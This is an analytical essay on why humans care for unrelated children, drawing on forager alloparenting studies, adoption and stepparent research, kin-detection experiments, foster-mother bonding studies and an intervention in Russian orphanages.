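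The researchers worked out relatedness from family trees covering 2,953 living and dead Agta. They measured reciprocity between households, not individuals. If a woman from household A was near a child from household B, they measured how much care A's children had received from anyone in B. The data on care received came from separate observations rather than from the sensors. They calculated a household's need by dividing its number of dependent children by its number of people old enough to help. To test the practice and signalling explanations, they checked whether girls under 16 or males aged 16 and over had more contacts than other caregivers.

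Relatedness and reciprocity predicted contacts about equally well. An increase of two standard deviations in relatedness went with about 18 percent more contacts, and the same increase in reciprocity with about 19 percent more. But relatedness mattered mainly because siblings in the same household spent a lot of time together. Among pairs from different households, the effect of relatedness fell to 1.5 percent, while that of reciprocity was still 18 percent. Both results control for whether the two families had neighbouring shelters.

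Males aged 16 and over had fewer contacts than other caregivers, which is evidence against costly signalling through childcare, though men could still impress mates by hunting. Girls had an estimated 1.43 times as many contacts, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.83 to 2.47, so the result is unclear and a large effect remains possible. The researchers also did not follow the girls into motherhood. Kramer and Veile describe a study that followed Maya farmers' daughters for 20 years. Girls who spent more than 20 percent of their time on childcare did not later have more children than those who spent less, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

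Page and colleagues then examined whether the effects of need and reciprocity varied between caregivers. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no effect, and 1.29 means about 29 percent more contacts.

| Caregiver's relationship to the child | Effect of the household's need | Effect of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Close kin (r = 0.5) | 1.49 | 1.18 |
| Distant kin (r up to 0.25) | 1.04, not significant | 1.21 |
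| Non-kin (no traceable relationship) | 1.01, not significant | 1.29 |

The researchers conclude that close kin respond to need because they benefit when their relatives survive. They also conclude that non-kin may avoid needy households that cannot return the help, but the evidence for this is weak. Avoidance would have produced a ratio below 1, but the ratio was almost exactly 1, so need seems to have made no difference to non-kin.

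Household composition might also explain the result for close kin. With parents left out, all the close kin were siblings, and many lived with the child. An older sister in a household with few other helpers may spend more time near the younger children simply because nobody else is there. In the reciprocity results, the 95 percent intervals for distant kin and non-kin overlap, so the test gives stronger evidence that reciprocity predicts contacts with all three groups than that it matters most for non-kin.

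### Whether reciprocity is enough

According to Page and colleagues, reciprocity can favour helping when Bp > C, where B is the benefit of receiving help later, C is what the helper loses by giving it now, and p is the probability of future interaction. Suppose a mother gains four times as much from a free hour as a neighbour loses by watching her child. If the two can swap roles, reciprocity can favour watching the child when p is above 25 percent. If a mother gains only 1.25 times as much from having her infant nursed as the other woman loses by nursing it, p has to be above 80 percent.

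These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why watching a child is easier to sustain than nursing one. A neighbour who watches a child loses only an hour or so if the family moves away without returning the favour. While the family stays, anyone in the household can return it, and they have many chances to do so. Help that is returned in this way has a negative c in Hamilton's rule, so it does not depend on kinship.

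In the Agta study, care tended to go both ways between the same households, but this does not show that caregivers insist on repayment. The observers counted watching a child and being close to it as care, so two families who enjoyed each other's company would score as reciprocal even if neither kept track of favours. Allowing for neighbouring shelters does not remove the effect of friendship. A drop in help to a household that had stopped returning it would be better evidence, but the sensors recorded each camp for only about a week.

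Much of the care may not depend on reciprocity. People under 17 accounted for 54 percent of the contacts with allomothers in both societies that Chaudhary and colleagues studied. From about the age of two, children spend much of their day in playgroups without adults, where older children supervise younger ones. The researchers think the older children join mainly because they enjoy playing with friends. Kramer and Veile found that siblings who looked after infants did not give up play, work or schooling to do so. If a child loses almost nothing by watching an unrelated toddler, selection against the behaviour will be very weak.

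The small effort involved and the help received in return could explain most of the watching. They are less convincing explanations for why unrelated people regularly carry, feed or nurse a child. The Agta sensors recorded a woman nursing an infant and a boy sitting beside one as the same kind of contact, so the study cannot show whether the more demanding care also depends on reciprocity. Testing that would require counting each kind of care separately and comparing what each household gave with what it received.

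### Hrdy's argument and the central role of mothers

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that shared care shaped human infants as well as the adults who look after them. She starts with how quickly women have children. Births among foragers average about 3.5 years apart, over a year less than among the bonobos at Wamba, and a human mother still has to support her older children when the next one arrives. Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents* (2009) uses tubers as an example of why weaned children needed help. Large tubers are hard to dig up and digest, so children could not have relied on them without capable adults. If mothers could not manage alone, infants who were better at attracting care from others would have been more likely to survive.

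Infants in some forager societies receive care from many people. Natural History's *Mothers and Others* reports that Efe babies are in contact with allomothers 40 percent of the time by three weeks of age and have 14 caretakers on average. Among the Mbendjele BaYaka, others help the mother respond to more than half of her baby's cries, according to Archaeology Magazine (2023). People also respond to unfamiliar infants' faces and cries, as Hrdy's argument would lead us to expect. But the infants of mammals whose mothers rear them alone also have large eyes and distress calls, so these features by themselves are not evidence of a history of shared care.

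The main objection is that mothers and close relatives still do most of the demanding work. Mothers provided more than half of direct care in Kramer and Veile's comparison. Anthropologists often describe the !Xun as mother-centred and the Baka as cooperative, but Tanaka and colleagues found that mothers held their children in similar shares of intervals, 16 percent among the !Xun and 17 percent among the Baka. People other than the mother held Baka children more often than !Xun children, but this did not replace the mother's own holding.

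Nursing accounts for much of the mother's lead. It made up 38 percent of mothers' direct care in the populations that Kramer and Veile studied themselves. If that proportion applies to their wider average, excluding nursing would raise other people's share of care from 43 to about 55 percent. Mothers would still provide more than any other single person in most cases.

Hrdy's argument can accommodate this objection because it requires several caregivers but doesn't require them to be unrelated. Fathers, siblings and aunts could have provided most of the help. Selection would then have favoured care for relatives, and non-kin would have helped because they lived in the same camps. A more serious difficulty is that Kramer and Veile detected no effect of help on birth intervals, the number of surviving children or infants' weight. But their samples were small, and mothers in difficulty may receive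 the most help, which would hide its benefits.

Biologists often call humans cooperative breeders, but in most such species the typical helper is a non-breeding adult. Such adults provide little of the care in forager camps. Chaudhary and colleagues cite a study in which 32 percent of Efe women of reproductive age were not reproducing, but these women provided only 12 percent of the care from people other than the mother. Among the Agta and BaYaka, the equivalent adults accounted for about 5 percent of contacts. Children provide much more of the help, even though they need care themselves.

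### What living foragers can show about the past

Humans lived as foragers for most of their history, but present-day foragers are not relics of that time. According to *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children*, the Agta of Palanan spend about a quarter of their working time on farming and wage labour. They also trade wild foods for rice. The !Xun in the 2026 study live in a settled village and wean children at about two to two and a half years. The Juǀ'hoan, a related people who were nomadic when researchers studied them, weaned children at three to four. Tanaka and colleagues think that porridge and cattle milk made the !Xun's earlier weaning possible. Childcare can evidently change when people settle, so a practice seen among foragers today may not be ancient.

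Foragers also differ too much for any one society to represent the past, so comparing many is more informative than choosing one. Konner (2016) argues that researchers should speak of several ancestral environments rather than one, although some generalisations still hold. Siblings and unrelated people provide much of the care among foragers in savannahs, deserts and tropical forests, so sharing care beyond the family does not depend on a particular habitat. Earlier foragers plausibly did the same, but this evidence cannot support precise estimates. Archaeology Magazine's report suggests that ancient infants had about 15 caregivers and nine hours of attentive care and contact a day, but it bases this on observations of one society, the BaYaka.

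Explaining care for non-kin depends most on who lived in ancient camps. If most people in a camp were close relatives, care for unrelated infants today could be a by-product of helping kin. If ancient camps mixed kin and non-kin as much as Agta camps do, that explanation is weaker, and more of the care has to be explained by how little carers lose by helping and by the help they get in return.

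## Adoptive parents and stepparents

Unlike the campmates who help with childcare among foragers, adoptive parents and stepparents take responsibility for the child themselves, often for 15 years or more. Some also have biological children, so researchers can compare how the same adults treat related and unrelated children.

### Adoption among relatives in Oceania

Adoption is an ordinary part of family life on many Pacific islands. In the 1970s, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins cited it as evidence against kin selection. The anthropologist Joan Silk answered him in *Adoption and Kinship in Oceania* (1980), which compared published accounts of a range of island societies. She found that most adopters were close relatives of the child, such as aunts, uncles or grandparents. Birth parents were often reluctant to give up a child and usually kept in touch afterwards. In some societies, adopters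 treated adopted children less favourably than their biological children.

*Demythologizing Adoption* (2008) reports that most Pacific adoptions took place between close kin, most commonly with one sibling adopting another's child. Flinn (1985), in *Adoption and Migration from Pulap, Caroline Islands*, describes adoption in Oceania as a transaction in which the birth parents transfer or share only some of their rights in the child. This makes it more like fosterage, in which the birth parents keep their claim, than like adoption under American or European law.

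A woman who adopts her sister's child is related to it by 0.25. In the first section's example, adoption gave an orphan 0.6 more offspring and left the caregiver with 0.1 fewer. For the aunt, rb would be 0.15, which exceeds her loss of 0.1, so adopting would satisfy Hamilton's rule. But many adopted children in Oceania had living parents who might have raised them. If adoption gives such a child only 0.1 more offspring, rb falls to 0.025, and the rule holds only if the aunt loses less than that. Her husband is usually unrelated to the child, so for him rb is zero in both cases.

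Childless adults can meet this condition easily, because they have no other children to neglect. The two red squirrels that adopted after losing their own litters were in the same position. *Demography and Kinship as Variables of Adoption in the Carolines* (Damas, 1983) describes a disagreement about how much childlessness matters. Ruth Goodenough had emphasised sterility as a reason for adoption in the Truk lagoon. Another anthropologist, Marshall, found more adoption on Namoluk even though people there were more fertile, and saw adoption as an expression of kinship. Ritter found that both sterility and kinship were important on Kosrae. On Pingelap Atoll, Damas found a clear link between the rates of adoption and childlessness.

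The high proportion of relatives among adopters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because on a small island a large share of the adults who could adopt a child may be related to it. The squirrel study addressed this by counting the unrelated females that could have adopted each orphan. A similar count for Pacific communities would show whether people choose relatives more often than chance. Kin selection is also not the only reason to choose relatives. Flinn notes that adoption can strengthen existing ties between families, as other exchanges among relatives do. An aunt who raises her sister's child may expect land, labour or support in return.

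### When the adopters are strangers

In industrial societies, many adopters have no family connection to the child. ASPE's *Adoption USA*, a chartbook from a US government survey of adoptive parents, describes three main routes to adoption: foster care, private domestic adoption and adoption from abroad. Relatives also use some of these routes, so a study of adoptive parents can include grandparents and aunts unless the researchers exclude them.

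Gibson (2009) notes that a strict reading of kin selection predicts more abuse and neglect of children adopted by strangers than of stepchildren. These adopted children are related to nobody in the home, whereas a stepchild is related to one of the adults and perhaps to half-siblings. The same reading predicts that parents will spend less on adopted children than on their own offspring.

*Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (Hamilton, Cheng and Powell, 2007) tested the prediction about investment by comparing types of family in a national survey of about 13,000 American households with a child in first grade. Of these households, 161 had two adoptive parents. In the basic comparison, these families invested more in the child than every other type of family did. Investment included money, time spent with the child and involvement in the child's school.

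Adoptive parents tend to be richer and better educated than other parents, which explained part of the difference. After Hamilton and colleagues adjusted for such factors, families with two adoptive parents invested about as much as families with two biological parents, and in most respects more than other types of family. The result contradicts the prediction that parents will give little to a child who shares none of their genes. It is weaker evidence that adoptive and biological parents are equally willing to give, because the researchers could adjust only for differences that the survey measured. Couples who spend years trying to become parents may want a child more than average, which questions about income would not reveal.

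### Comparing children within one family

A comparison within families removes this problem. Suppose that what a parent gives a child depends on the family, on any bias for or against adopted children, and on the child's need:

I = F + dA + gN

I is the amount invested. F stands for everything that affects all the children in a family equally, such as the parents' wealth and their desire for children. A is 1 for an adopted child and 0 for a genetic one, so d is the parents' bias. N is the child's need, and g is how much more the parents give for each unit of need. Subtracting the amount for a genetic child from the amount for an adopted child in the same family gives:

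difference = d + g × (difference in need)

F has dropped out even if no one measured it, but need has not, and differences in need can hide a bias. If parents spend $200 less on an adopted child than on a genetic child with the same needs, d is −200. But if they also spend $500 more for each additional unit of need, and the adopted child needs one unit more, they will spend $300 more on the adopted child.

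Gibson surveyed parents who had at least one genetic child and one adopted child over the age of 22, and she expected them to favour the genetic child. Instead, every significant difference favoured the adopted one. Parents were more likely to have provided adopted children with preschool, private tutoring, summer school, cars, rent, personal loans and time with sports.

The adopted children also had more difficulties. They had completed fewer years of schooling, and more of them had divorced, been in trouble with the police, received public assistance or needed treatment for mental health, alcohol or drug problems. Gibson concludes that parents gave them more because they needed help more often, not because the parents preferred them. Tutoring and summer school fit this explanation because they are often remedial. Preschool fits it less well, since difficulties in adulthood, such as divorce,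 cannot explain help given in early childhood.

Loehlin (2007) followed up 324 adopted and 142 biological children from 300 families and also found somewhat less positive adult outcomes among the adopted children, though most people in both groups were doing well. Relatives by birth resembled each other more than adoptive relatives did, which suggests that genes contributed to the outcomes. Some of the adopted children's greater need may therefore have come from their genes or from experiences before the adoption, rather than from anything the adoptive parents did.

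Gibson's sample was small. Parents returned 126 of 300 questionnaires, or 42 percent, according to a comment by the reader Rudy Owens on Frost's blog post about the study, *Adoption and parental investment* (2009). Parents who had fallen out with an adopted child may have been less likely to reply. Those who did reply were describing their own fairness, and may have remembered the help they gave to a troubled child better than routine help to an easy one. The survey is still good evidence against a large bias towards genetic children, because adopted children's greater need would have to hide such a bias, and parents would have to keep providing for that need.

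The way the parents in Gibson's study responded to their unrelated children's need is itself hard to explain by kin selection. Among the Agta, only close kin had more contact with a child when its household needed more help, yet these parents responded as close kin would.

Adopting a child may disadvantage the parents' other children. Fletcher (2016) found that boys from low-income families completed less education if they had an adopted sibling, while boys from higher-income families did not. The effect was larger when the siblings were close in age and smaller for girls. Competition for money and attention would explain this pattern, although poor families that adopt may also differ from other poor families in ways that affect schooling. Hamilton's rule measures cost in lost reproduction, which this finding does not establish because men with less schooling do not necessarily have fewer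 children.

### How much greater the risk to stepchildren is

The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found that parents were more likely to abuse or kill stepchildren than genetic children. They explained this by kin selection. Parents who cared indiscriminately would have spent effort on other people's offspring, so selection should have made parental feelings depend on whether a child is likely to be the parent's own. In their account, love restrains a parent who is angry or exhausted, and stepparents usually love the child less. Daly and Wilson did not claim that selection favoured killing stepchildren.

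Daly and Wilson reported that stepfathers in Britain beat young children to death at more than 100 times the rate of genetic fathers. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson repeated the analysis with updated figures in *Child homicides by stepfathers* (2019) and found that the risk to young stepchildren was about 16 times the risk to genetic children. After they adjusted for the father's age, the risk from stepfathers who lived with the child fell to about six times the risk from genetic fathers. Stepchildren above the age of four were at no greater risk.

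The father's age matters because young men commit more violence of every kind, and the stepfathers of very young children are often young. Poverty, drug use and earlier violence could explain more of the difference if they are also more common among these stepfathers, so even a ratio of six after adjustment does not show that the missing genetic tie is the cause.

The ratio also depends on how many children live with stepfathers, which is hard to count. Suppose fathers and stepfathers together kill 100 children, and stepfathers kill 10 of them. If 1 percent of children live with a stepfather, they are killed at about 11 times the rate of other children. If the true share is 2 percent, because surveys missed boyfriends who had recently moved in, the ratio is only about 5.4. Police may count such a boyfriend as a stepfather after a killing even though no survey would have counted him before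 it.

These studies measure something very different from Gibson's. Owens objects that Gibson's 126 replies cannot outweigh the 87,789 abuse records that Daly and Wilson used. Frost answers that the comparison is mistaken because most of the non-biological fathers in those records were stepfathers, whereas Gibson studied people who had chosen to adopt. Frost is right that more records of stepfathers would not show how adopters behave. Spending and violence can also vary independently. Very few stepparents kill a child, so the relative difference in killing rates between stepparents and biological parents can be large even if the average parent in each group treats children almost identically.

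Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster (2001) studied ordinary treatment through men's spending on 635 children. Men who lived with both genetic children and stepchildren spent similar amounts on them. Like Gibson's, this comparison is within families, and it makes a general indifference to stepchildren unlikely. But men who have a child with a woman who is already a mother are probably more committed to the family than other stepfathers, so the result may not apply to all stepfathers. Researchers could test the kin selection account of violence in the same way, by examining whether men who assault a stepchild also assault their genetic children in the same home.

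### Choosing a child and choosing a partner

Kinship cannot explain why adoptive parents and stepparents differ, since neither is related to the child. Gibson argues that adoptive families result from parenting effort, the time and resources an adult spends on raising young, while stepfamilies result from mating effort, which is what an adult spends on finding and keeping a partner. A man who wants to live with a woman may accept her child even if he did not want a child.

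| | Adoptive parents | Stepparent |
|---|---|---|
| What the adult sought | A child | Usually a partner |
| Adults in the home related to the child | Usually none | The partner |
| Assessment by an agency or court | Usual | Rare, unless the stepparent adopts |
| Child's age at the start | Often under a year, but varies | Any age |
| Birth parent outside the home | Usually has no legal claim | Often still involved |

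Some stepparents adopt their partner's child and so are also adoptive parents in law. For this reason, the survey behind *Adoption USA* excluded adopted children who lived with a biological parent.

Choice and screening both affect who becomes an adoptive parent. People who dislike children rarely apply to adopt, and applicants often face a long and expensive process that many others would abandon. Public child welfare agencies, which oversee adoptions from foster care, may turn away people with a record of violence, but nobody screens stepparents this way. Adopters as a group would therefore treat children better than stepparents do even if adults felt the same about adopted children and stepchildren. For the same reason, we cannot use adoptive parents to estimate how a randomly chosen adult would treat a stranger's child.

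Many adopters also give up little by adopting. Frost points out that most have fertility problems and would otherwise have no children. For them, c in Hamilton's rule is close to zero, as it probably was for the elderly bonobo Chio, but this does not explain why they want to adopt. Gibson suggests that people have a drive to be parents, which they can satisfy by adopting. This is a by-product explanation, since the drive usually leads people to have children of their own. She also mentions that adopting lets a couple escape being judged for having no children. In an earlier study, people associated the childless with words such as "materialistic" and "selfish", and thought of parents as loving and hard-working. Both reasons apply less obviously to the parents in Gibson's own sample, who all had genetic children as well, although some may have adopted before they conceived.

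The mating-effort hypothesis, unlike the parenting-effort hypothesis, predicts that a man who supports a stepchild to please its mother should largely stop when the relationship ends, unless he has become attached to the child. Male macaques and gorillas may improve their chances with females by caring for infants. Stepfathers resemble them more closely than adoptive fathers do, because a stepchild's mother is alive and can see how the stepfather treats her child.

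Grandparents show the same contrast between stepchildren and adopted children. *Grandparental Childcare for Biological, Adopted, and Step-Offspring* used two sets of cross-national survey data and found that grandparents provided less childcare in step-relationships than in biological ones, but found no difference between adoptive and biological relationships. It suggests that similar attachment, selection effects and greater need in adoptive families may explain the lack of difference, and notes that some adopted children are relatives. Kin selection predicts the reduced care for stepchildren but not the equal care for adopted children.

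### How people recognise their siblings

Adoptive parents usually start living with a child earlier than stepparents do, and some begin caring for the child within days of birth. This could matter if people use such early experience as a cue of kinship. The best evidence that they do comes from research on siblings.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that the mind keeps an estimate, called a kinship index, of how closely related each familiar person is to oneself. The index would affect how willing someone is to help that person and how disgusting they find the idea of sex with them. Its two cues would be seeing one's own mother care for the other person as a newborn and the number of years the two children lived together while their parents looked after them. Only an older sibling can have seen the other as a newborn, so a younger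 sibling would have to rely on years lived together.

The researchers asked more than 600 people about their families, how often they helped each sibling and how they felt about sibling incest. Among people who had not seen the sibling as a newborn with their mother, those who had lived with the sibling longer helped more (185 pairs) and had a stronger aversion to incest. People who had seen the sibling as a newborn with their mother helped a lot, however long the two had lived together.

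Older siblings could have had both cues, so Lieberman and colleagues used 128 pairs to compare them.

| Cue | Correlation with help to a younger sibling | After allowing for the other cue |
|---|---|---|
| Saw mother care for the newborn | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Years lived together | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Seeing the newborn seems to matter more, but neither cue explains much of the variation in help. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10 percent of it. About 84 percent of older siblings had seen the newborn, so only around 20 of the 128 pairs could have lacked this cue, and those pairs probably came from unusual families.

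A simpler explanation is that people grow fond of anyone they live with for a long time. Lieberman and colleagues' main evidence against it is that the same experiences predicted aversion to incest. Fondness alone would not explain this, but a mechanism for recognising relatives should both promote help and prevent inbreeding. Years spent living with an opposite-sex sibling also predicted how wrong people thought incest between other siblings was, but years with a same-sex sibling did not. If the cause were a stable or traditional family, both should have predicted it. But the same-sex comparison had only 30 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

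In *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016) repeated the test in six samples from the United States, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, with a total of 802 people and 1,356 sibling pairs. The results supported the original pattern, including in a village in Dominica where many people grew their own food. Seeing one's father with the newborn had no effect. Five of the six samples were university students, and Lieberman took part in both studies, so a test by an unconnected team would add more than another sample of students.

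### Whether these cues work for adopted children

If the mind infers kinship from shared upbringing, unrelated children who grow up together should come to treat each other as siblings. Lieberman and colleagues found some direct evidence of this. Even when people believed that a sibling was adopted or a stepsibling, the number of years they had lived together predicted help and aversion to incest. Across the whole sample, years together predicted these responses better than beliefs about kinship did.

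Two natural experiments support the same conclusion. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children who grew up together in peer groups rarely married each other later. In Taiwan, some families adopted infant girls as future wives for their sons. Sznycer and colleagues report that these marriages produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often than marriages between people who had grown up apart. The families wanted the marriages to succeed, so social disapproval cannot easily explain these results. Some researchers dispute the interpretation that growing up together reduces sexual attraction, and marriage records measure attraction only indirectly. Research on the kibbutzim has also linked growing up together to greater altruism, which is more relevant to adoption.

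Adoptive Families' *It's in Their Genes* describes a study of adolescents adopted as infants, which found that adoptive siblings were as close as biological siblings. Biological siblings considered themselves more alike, but closeness evidently did not depend on this resemblance.

The evidence is less clear for the stronger cue, seeing one's mother with a newborn. In most of the samples, Sznycer and colleagues counted this cue as present only if the siblings had the same biological mother. The measure therefore mixes the experience with biological kinship. A girl who watched her mother feed an adopted newborn every day would have been recorded as lacking the cue. Lieberman and colleagues found that the cue still predicted help after they controlled for people's beliefs about kinship (a correlation of 0.27). But only a comparison of siblings adopted at birth with siblings adopted later would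 show whether the experience has the same effect when the baby is unrelated. The Argentine study came closer, since it asked only whether participants had lived with the sibling during the sibling's first year.

Parents have different information about kinship than siblings do, so the theory needs a further step to cover them. A woman knows which child she gave birth to, and this should outweigh any number of years spent living with another child, but a man can't be as certain which children are his. *Human Kin Detection* (Bressan and Kramer, 2015) notes that people in many cultures insist that babies look like the mother's husband, and that observers who believe two strangers are related see more resemblance between them. Beliefs can therefore affect how people judge kinship, even if they added little to the effect of years spent together in the sibling study. For adoptive parents, belief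 and experience conflict, because they know that the child is not theirs by birth but they feed it, sleep near it and watch it grow up, as genetic parents do.

The by-product explanation has two possible versions. In one, daily life with a child raises the parent's kinship index, and the parent comes to feel as if the child were related. In the other, care and contact produce attachment directly, without the mind estimating kinship. Both predict that adoptive parents will become devoted to a child they have raised from infancy, so we can't use that devotion to tell which version is right. We can't use the sibling studies either, because growing up with another child differs from looking after one.

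Both versions also predict that stepparents who arrive early in a child's life will come to resemble adoptive parents more than those who arrive late. Deaths among very young stepchildren do not refute this, because a man who kills an infant has usually had little time to become attached to it. Infants are also much easier to injure, and they cry more. A good test would compare stepparents and adopters who had met a child at the same age and spent the same number of years with it. If adopters still did more for the child, their original wish for one or the screening they went through would explain the difference better than living together would.

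## Foster parents and orphanage staff

Adoptive parents usually expect to raise a child to adulthood. A foster parent may have to give the child back after a few months, and orphanage staff look after groups of children in shifts, for pay. Some of these adults become devoted to the unrelated children in their care, while others stay detached. They differ in how long they spend with a child, whether they are responsible for that child in particular, how many others they look after and whether they expect to lose the child. Comparing them can help show which of these conditions affect how devoted they become.

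### Foster mothers who see the child as their own

*This Is My Child* (Dozier and Lindhiem, 2006) studied 84 pairs of foster parents and children, mostly from cities in the mid-Atlantic United States. The children were between five months and five years old and had entered foster care as infants or toddlers. The researchers measured the foster mothers' commitment with a 5- to 15-minute interview. *"This Is My Baby Interview" and Coding Manual* (Bates and Dozier) gives the questions and scoring rules. The interviewer asks, for example, whether the mother ever wishes she could raise the child and how much she would miss them if they left. Raters then use the recording and transcript to score her commitment from 1 to 5.

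Bates and Dozier give a foster mother a high score if she has "psychologically adopted" the child, even if she doesn't plan to adopt legally. A mother who would love to keep the child but knows she can't, and does her best for it in the meantime, gets a very high score. One who remarks offhandedly that she has thought about adopting gets a much lower one. Some foster mothers protect themselves against loss, for instance by not holding the baby much. Those who hold back and see no harm in it get the lowest ratings, while those who try to hold back but fall in love with the child anyway get higher ones.

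Dozier and Lindhiem found that foster mothers were more committed to children who had arrived at a younger age, and less committed if they had fostered many children before. The more committed mothers were also more likely to adopt the child or keep the child long term.

Mothers who had fostered more children tended to be less attached, which is the opposite of what sensitisation in rats might suggest. Foster mothers may learn to hold back emotionally after repeated losses. Alternatively, mothers who become very attached to their first or second foster child may adopt that child and stop fostering, so the women who have fostered 20 children would be those who never became attached enough to adopt. Researchers could separate these explanations by interviewing the same mothers through several placements.

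The link with lasting placements is also hard to interpret. The interview asks whether the mother wishes she could raise the child, so it partly measures her interest in keeping the child. The expected length of the placement may also affect her commitment, since a mother who has heard that the child will probably stay has less reason to hold back. The child's behaviour may matter too. *Caregiver commitment to foster children* found that commitment was associated with children's behaviour among 102 pairs, but either could affect the other.

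Relatives who foster do not seem more committed than unrelated foster parents. *Comparing Kin and Non-Kin Foster Parent's Commitment to Their Young Children* (Norwood, 2011) compared 30 foster mothers who were related to the child with 33 who were not, and found that the unrelated mothers were more committed. This is a poor test of kin selection, because relatives who foster are often poorer, live in worse housing and get less support from child protection services. Some may also have taken in a child because of a family crisis, whereas an unrelated foster mother has usually volunteered. All the families were receiving clinical help, so they may not represent other foster families. Still, we would not expect a large effect of relatedness on commitment to disappear completely.

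### The first months with a foster infant

In *Foster Mother–Infant Bonding* (2013), Bick, Dozier and colleagues followed 43 foster mothers and their infants, who were 8.5 months old on average at the start. The mothers first came to the laboratory within 60 days of the infant's arrival and returned about three months later, by which time 10 of the infants had left their care.

At each stage, the researchers separated mother and infant for 45 minutes, took a urine sample from the mother, had her cuddle the infant for half an hour and took another sample. They used the difference between the samples to measure how much oxytocin she had produced. They also showed her pictures of her foster infant, a child whose picture she had already seen and a child she had never seen, and recorded her P3, an electrical response in the brain about 0.3 seconds after a person sees something that holds her attention.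 They then filmed ten minutes of play and rated her delight in the infant from 1 to 5.

The mother's P3 was larger for her own foster infant than for either of the other children at both visits, so her response to her infant was distinct within the first two months. Seeing a child's picture beforehand made no difference. However, Bick and colleagues acknowledge that a face the mother sees every day is far more familiar than one from a picture, and familiarity alone could explain the larger response.

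Cuddling did not raise oxytocin on average, so the researchers asked whether mothers whose oxytocin rose more also differed in other ways. The table gives the strength of each link on a standardised scale, where 0 means no link.

| Compared with the change in oxytocin | First visit (41 mothers) | Second visit (32 mothers) |
|---|---|---|
| Delight during play | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Brain response to all the children's faces | 0.34 | 0.02, not significant |
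| Extra brain response to own foster infant | −0.12, not significant | 0.35 |
| Commitment | −0.25, not significant | 0.04, not significant |

Bick and colleagues suggest that as the mothers formed a bond, their interest narrowed from infants in general to one infant. The evidence for this change is weak. A link can be significant at one visit and not at the other without having really changed. A rough test using the published coefficients, which treats the visits as separate samples, gives p of about 0.05 for the strengthening of the link with the mother's own infant and 0.12 for the weakening of the link with faces in general. The measures were also unstable. A mother's change in oxytocin at the first visit was almost unrelated to her change at the second (a correlation of 0.10), and the same was true of her extra response to her own infant (0.07).

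Oxytocin may also rise when a woman cuddles any child. *Mothers' Concentrations of Oxytocin Following Close, Physical Interactions* (Bick and Dozier, 2010) reports on 35 mothers who played a computer game that involved close contact, once with their own child and once with an unfamiliar one. The mothers produced oxytocin even with the unfamiliar child, so the hormone is not a reliable sign that a woman has bonded with a particular infant.

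Commitment was not linked to oxytocin, but it seems to have increased as mothers spent longer with the infant. The average score was 3.45 at the first visit and 4.18 at the second. Mothers whose infants left between the visits did not differ significantly from the others in their first scores, so their departure is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Every first interview took place before the infant had been in the home for two months, the minimum Bates and Dozier set for using the interview. *Caregiver commitment to foster children* found that commitment was highly stable over 11 months. Both results could be correct if most of the increase happens early, or if nearly all mothers become more committed while the differences between them remain.

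### Fathers who do most of the caring

If time with a child makes an adult more responsive to it, fathers who do most of the childcare should respond more like mothers. Abraham and colleagues tested this in 2014 by scanning parents while they watched videos of parents with infants. According to *Disentangling the Effect of Sex and Caregiving Role*, they compared mothers who were the main caregivers, those mothers' male partners (who did less of the care), and gay fathers who were the main caregivers.

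The gay fathers' amygdalae were as active as the mothers'. Their superior temporal sulcus, a region that helps people interpret what others are doing, was as active as the other fathers'. These two regions worked together more closely in fathers who spent more time looking after their infants. Adoptive and biological gay fathers did not differ in behaviour, oxytocin levels or the activity of any brain region. This comparison is especially relevant to care for non-kin because the men in both groups were main caregivers.

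The finding suggests that a genetic tie makes little difference when a man does most of the caring, but a brain-scanning study can easily miss a moderate difference. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* notes that researchers have not used this comparison widely, so it needs to be repeated.

The link with childcare also has more than one possible explanation. Spending time with an infant may change a father's brain, or men who respond strongly to infants may choose to spend more time with them. The gay fathers also differed from the other fathers in more than childcare, since no mother shared the work at home and many of them had probably gone to great trouble to become parents. A stronger test would scan men before a child arrived and again months later. Ideally, something outside their control, such as a change in parental leave rules, would determine how much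 care they gave.

### Why staff in St. Petersburg kept their distance

A project in three Russian orphanages provides better evidence about conditions because it changed how the same staff worked. *The Effects of Improving Caregiving on Early Development*, by Groark, McCall and colleagues, describes these orphanages, called Baby Homes, which took children from birth to age four. Their food, medical care, toys and staffing levels were adequate by American standards. About half of the children had no diagnosed disability.

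However, no adult had much chance to get to know a child. Many caregivers worked part-time or in shifts that could last 24 hours or more, and about 30 percent left each year. A group of 12 to 14 children might have nine caregivers in a week, plus substitutes. Children also moved to a new group with new staff at about 3, 9, 12 and 24 months. A child could have 60 to 100 caregivers in its first two years, and probably didn't see the same one two days in a row.

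Staff interacted little with the children. In three-hour observations, they spent less than 20 minutes in free interaction that they had started with infants, and only one or two minutes responding to something an infant had done. They left infants crying for 10 to 12 minutes and did not talk to infants while feeding them.

Groark and colleagues attribute this partly to the staff's effort not to become attached. Staff believed that children who were used to affection would find it harder to adapt to the harsher orphanages they would enter later. The staff also wanted to avoid the pain of an inevitable separation. Most were parents themselves, so they presumably knew how to comfort a baby. Some foster mothers keep a similar distance, but in these orphanages it was normal practice.

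### What the project changed

The researchers made two kinds of change. The first was a course in warm and responsive care. Specialists from each home took it and then taught the caregivers on 25 working days over 12 to 15 weeks. Special teachers later watched each caregiver with the children at least three times and gave her feedback.

The second was a reorganisation of the wards, which gave each child fewer and steadier caregivers.

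| | Before | After the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Children in a group | 12 to 14 | About 6 or 7 |
| Caregivers in a week, without substitutes | 9 | About 6 |
| Primary caregivers for each small group | No such post | 2 |
| Moves to new staff | At about 3, 9, 12 and 24 months | None |
| Days in a row a main caregiver worked | 2 to 3 | 4 to 5 |
| Share of days in a month she worked | 30 to 40 percent | About 60 percent |

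The two primary caregivers worked overlapping schedules so that the children saw at least one of them every day. For an hour twice a day, they stayed in a room with their own small group and received no visitors. The wards also got new furniture and more toys, and children of different ages and disabilities now lived together.

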